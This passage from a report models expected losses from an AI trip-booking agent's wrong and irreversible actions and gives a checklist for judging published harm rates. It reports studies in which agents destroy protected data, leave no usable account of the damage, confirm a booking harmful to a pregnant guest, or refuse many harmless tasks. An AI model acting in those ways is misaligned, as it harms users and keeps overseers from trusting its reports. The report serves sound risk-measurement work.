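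Real agents also make many wrong writes because they found the wrong information. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 60% of the failures in the database were writes to the wrong record or with the wrong value. A typical mistake was picking the wrong one of two similarly named records. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured how many extra steps each wrong decision added in three simulated worlds. Where the number of extra steps differed, errors that followed a misread fact added more than errors by an agent that had read everything correctly.

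The expected loss per run is

(48.8 × $1 + 21.9 × $20 + 5.8 × $500) / 1,000 = $3.39

Irreversible harms are about 8% of all harms but cause 86% of this loss. At 100,000 runs a month, the company should expect 580 irreversible harms and a total loss of about $339,000.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar formula from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default by the share of the debt it would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far its effects reach. They calculate the first factor from the chance of a harmful action at each step, using the constant-rate model. The trip agent has about a 0.13% chance of a harmful action at each step, so 7.4% of its runs cause harm. Using its average error rate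 of 0.9% instead would give 41.7%, more than five times as high.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn that a single dollar figure hides a value judgement when some of the harms have no agreed price. If the trip agent could send a traveller's passport details to a stranger, the company should report the number of such cases separately.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the other inputs as they were.

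| Change | Irreversible harms per 1,000 runs | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | $3.39 |
| Half as many read errors reach a write | 3.4 | $2.03 |
| The error rate of the ticket purchase falls to 0.1% | 5.3 | $3.14 |
| Someone stops every direct write error | 4.8 | $2.72 |
| A check at the purchase catches half of the read errors that get there | 3.4 | $2.19 |
| One reversible harm in 20 turns out to be permanent and costs $500 | 8.2 | $4.60 |
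| 55% of read errors reach a write | 27.4 | $15.61 |

Halving the agent's error rate at the irreversible step prevents 0.5 irreversible harms per 1,000 runs, while halving the read errors that reach a write prevents 2.4. The company could get most of this benefit without checking all 48 reads, by comparing the name, date and destination with the traveller's original request just before the agent buys the ticket. If that check caught half of the read errors that reached it, it would save $1.20 per run, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that.

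The share of read errors that reach a write is also the hardest input to guess. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester, and compared the result with the same model's normal run on the same task. Of 516 runs that were correct without the change, 286 (55%) went wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the mistake and repeat the call correctly. The seven models were older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and many of the tasks only required an answer, so 55% is not an estimate of how many read errors lead to wrong writes today. But it shows that one in ten could be far too low, and the last row of the table shows how a higher share would change the result.

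The losses depend on whether people can actually undo the writes that the analyst has called reversible. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents built on six small open-weight models the same kinds of hazardous task on nine database systems. With default settings, 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite ended in a permanent loss of protected data. None of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra did, because it takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. (Across all systems, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy in more than half of the trials with a loss.) In a separate test with scripted mistakes on four systems, the vendors' minimum backup setup restored all the protected data. An operator can test whether writes are reversible by making the mistakes on purpose and trying to undo them.

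The cost of compensable writes should be tested in a similar way, since Waghmare and Sufi note that such an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A cancelled room may cost $20, but a traveller who arrives at midnight to find no room has lost more than the fee. If each compensable harm cost $132, these harms would cost the company as much in total as the irreversible ones.

### When errors cluster

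So far every run has had the same error rates. Suppose instead that a tenth of the runs have error rates ten times as high and the rest have no errors.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors in a tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms per 1,000 runs | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Runs with an original error | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Runs with any harm | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Average number of original errors in a run that has any | 1.3 | 5.4 |

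(If two errors affect the same ticket, they do only one harm between them. Allowing for this would lower the irreversible harms by about 3% in the clustered case and by less than 1% in the other.)

The expected loss is still $3.39 per run, but far fewer runs contain an error. An analyst who knew only that 10% of runs contained an error and applied the constant-rate model would calculate an error rate of 0.18% per step, a fifth of the true average. If the company can recognise the error-prone tenth of runs in advance, perhaps because those trips all involve the same airline's website, it can assign them to a person.

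Evidence from real models suggests that clustering is common. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found that models reading screens repeatedly misread the same elements. When one small model misread the same piece of text in two runs, it produced the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in a control with independent errors.

Finding the bad tenth may take many runs, though. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine models repeat 20 customer-service and IT tasks designed to make damage fairly likely. Each model damaged data on one to seven tasks, but no model did so in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs of the task for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

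### Harm from facts the agent read correctly

The trip agent's harms all start with a misreading or a wrong write, but an agent can also cause harm by reading every fact correctly and failing to combine them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 600 booking and office tasks. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page mentions the conflict, so the agent has to notice it before confirming the booking.

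General-purpose agents built on models such as Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash confirmed the harmful booking in 18% to 92% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. They had nearly always opened the page containing the deciding fact, and those that reasoned first often wrote down the conflict but still confirmed the booking. When the user's instruction stated the conflict in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1% and 22%. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 confirmed at most 4% of the harmful bookings, but in three of their five configurations they completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions.

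If one trip in 1,000 contained a conflict like this, the first group's rates would add 0.2 to 0.9 irreversible harms per 1,000 runs. At the upper end, that is almost as many as the trip agent causes through direct errors at the purchase. A test that only compared each booking with the request would miss all of these added harms.

Omissions also need their own branch. In *OfficePrism*, 28% of the failures in the database were required writes that the agent never made. The trip example has no term for a ticket that the agent forgets to buy.

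### A checklist for published harm rates

Many published rates lack the information needed to use them in a calculation like this one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading AI models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Before relying on a harm rate, a reader should ask:

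1. What is the unit? The trip agent causes an irreversible harm in about 1 in 172 runs, or 1 in 10,000 steps. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

2. What counts as an error? In one test in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, GPT-6.1 replied to the user in 16.7% of the cases where it should have called a tool, usually to make a write that the user had just confirmed. The test scored this caution as an error, but it would rarely cause the same harm as a wrong write.

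3. How long were the tested runs? If the trip agent's test runs had the same 12 writes but only 8 reads, they would produce 1.8 irreversible harms per 1,000 runs instead of 5.8.

4. Does the rate count harms before or after recovery, and who has to notice them? Kaya and colleagues counted only losses that remained after an attempt to restore the data. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, so an operator who relied on the agent's reports might never make that attempt.

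5. Which classes of action does it cover? *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) compared decisions in which the tempting wrong option was a write with decisions in which it was a read. Accuracy was almost the same (83% and 84%), but irreversible errors occurred in 10.0% of the first group and 1.7% of the second.

6. Is severity shown separately? *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of mistakes in chatbot answers, gives the expected number per million queries at six levels of severity. It also matters how the levels were set. In Khurdi's study, one run reassigned 189 customer cases that it should have left alone, and still received a low severity grade because the grade depended on the tool and not on the number of records.

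7. How wide is the interval? If the company had seen six irreversible harms in 1,000 independent test runs, the 95% interval would be about 220 to 1,300 harms a month. Repeating tasks makes it wider. Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 1,000 runs were 100 tasks repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only about 530 independent runs.

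8. How much exposure is there? The trip agent's 5.8 irreversible harms per 1,000 runs amount to about 19 a day. The same system can therefore seem low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, would require anyone comparing deployed systems to state the exposure behind each count.
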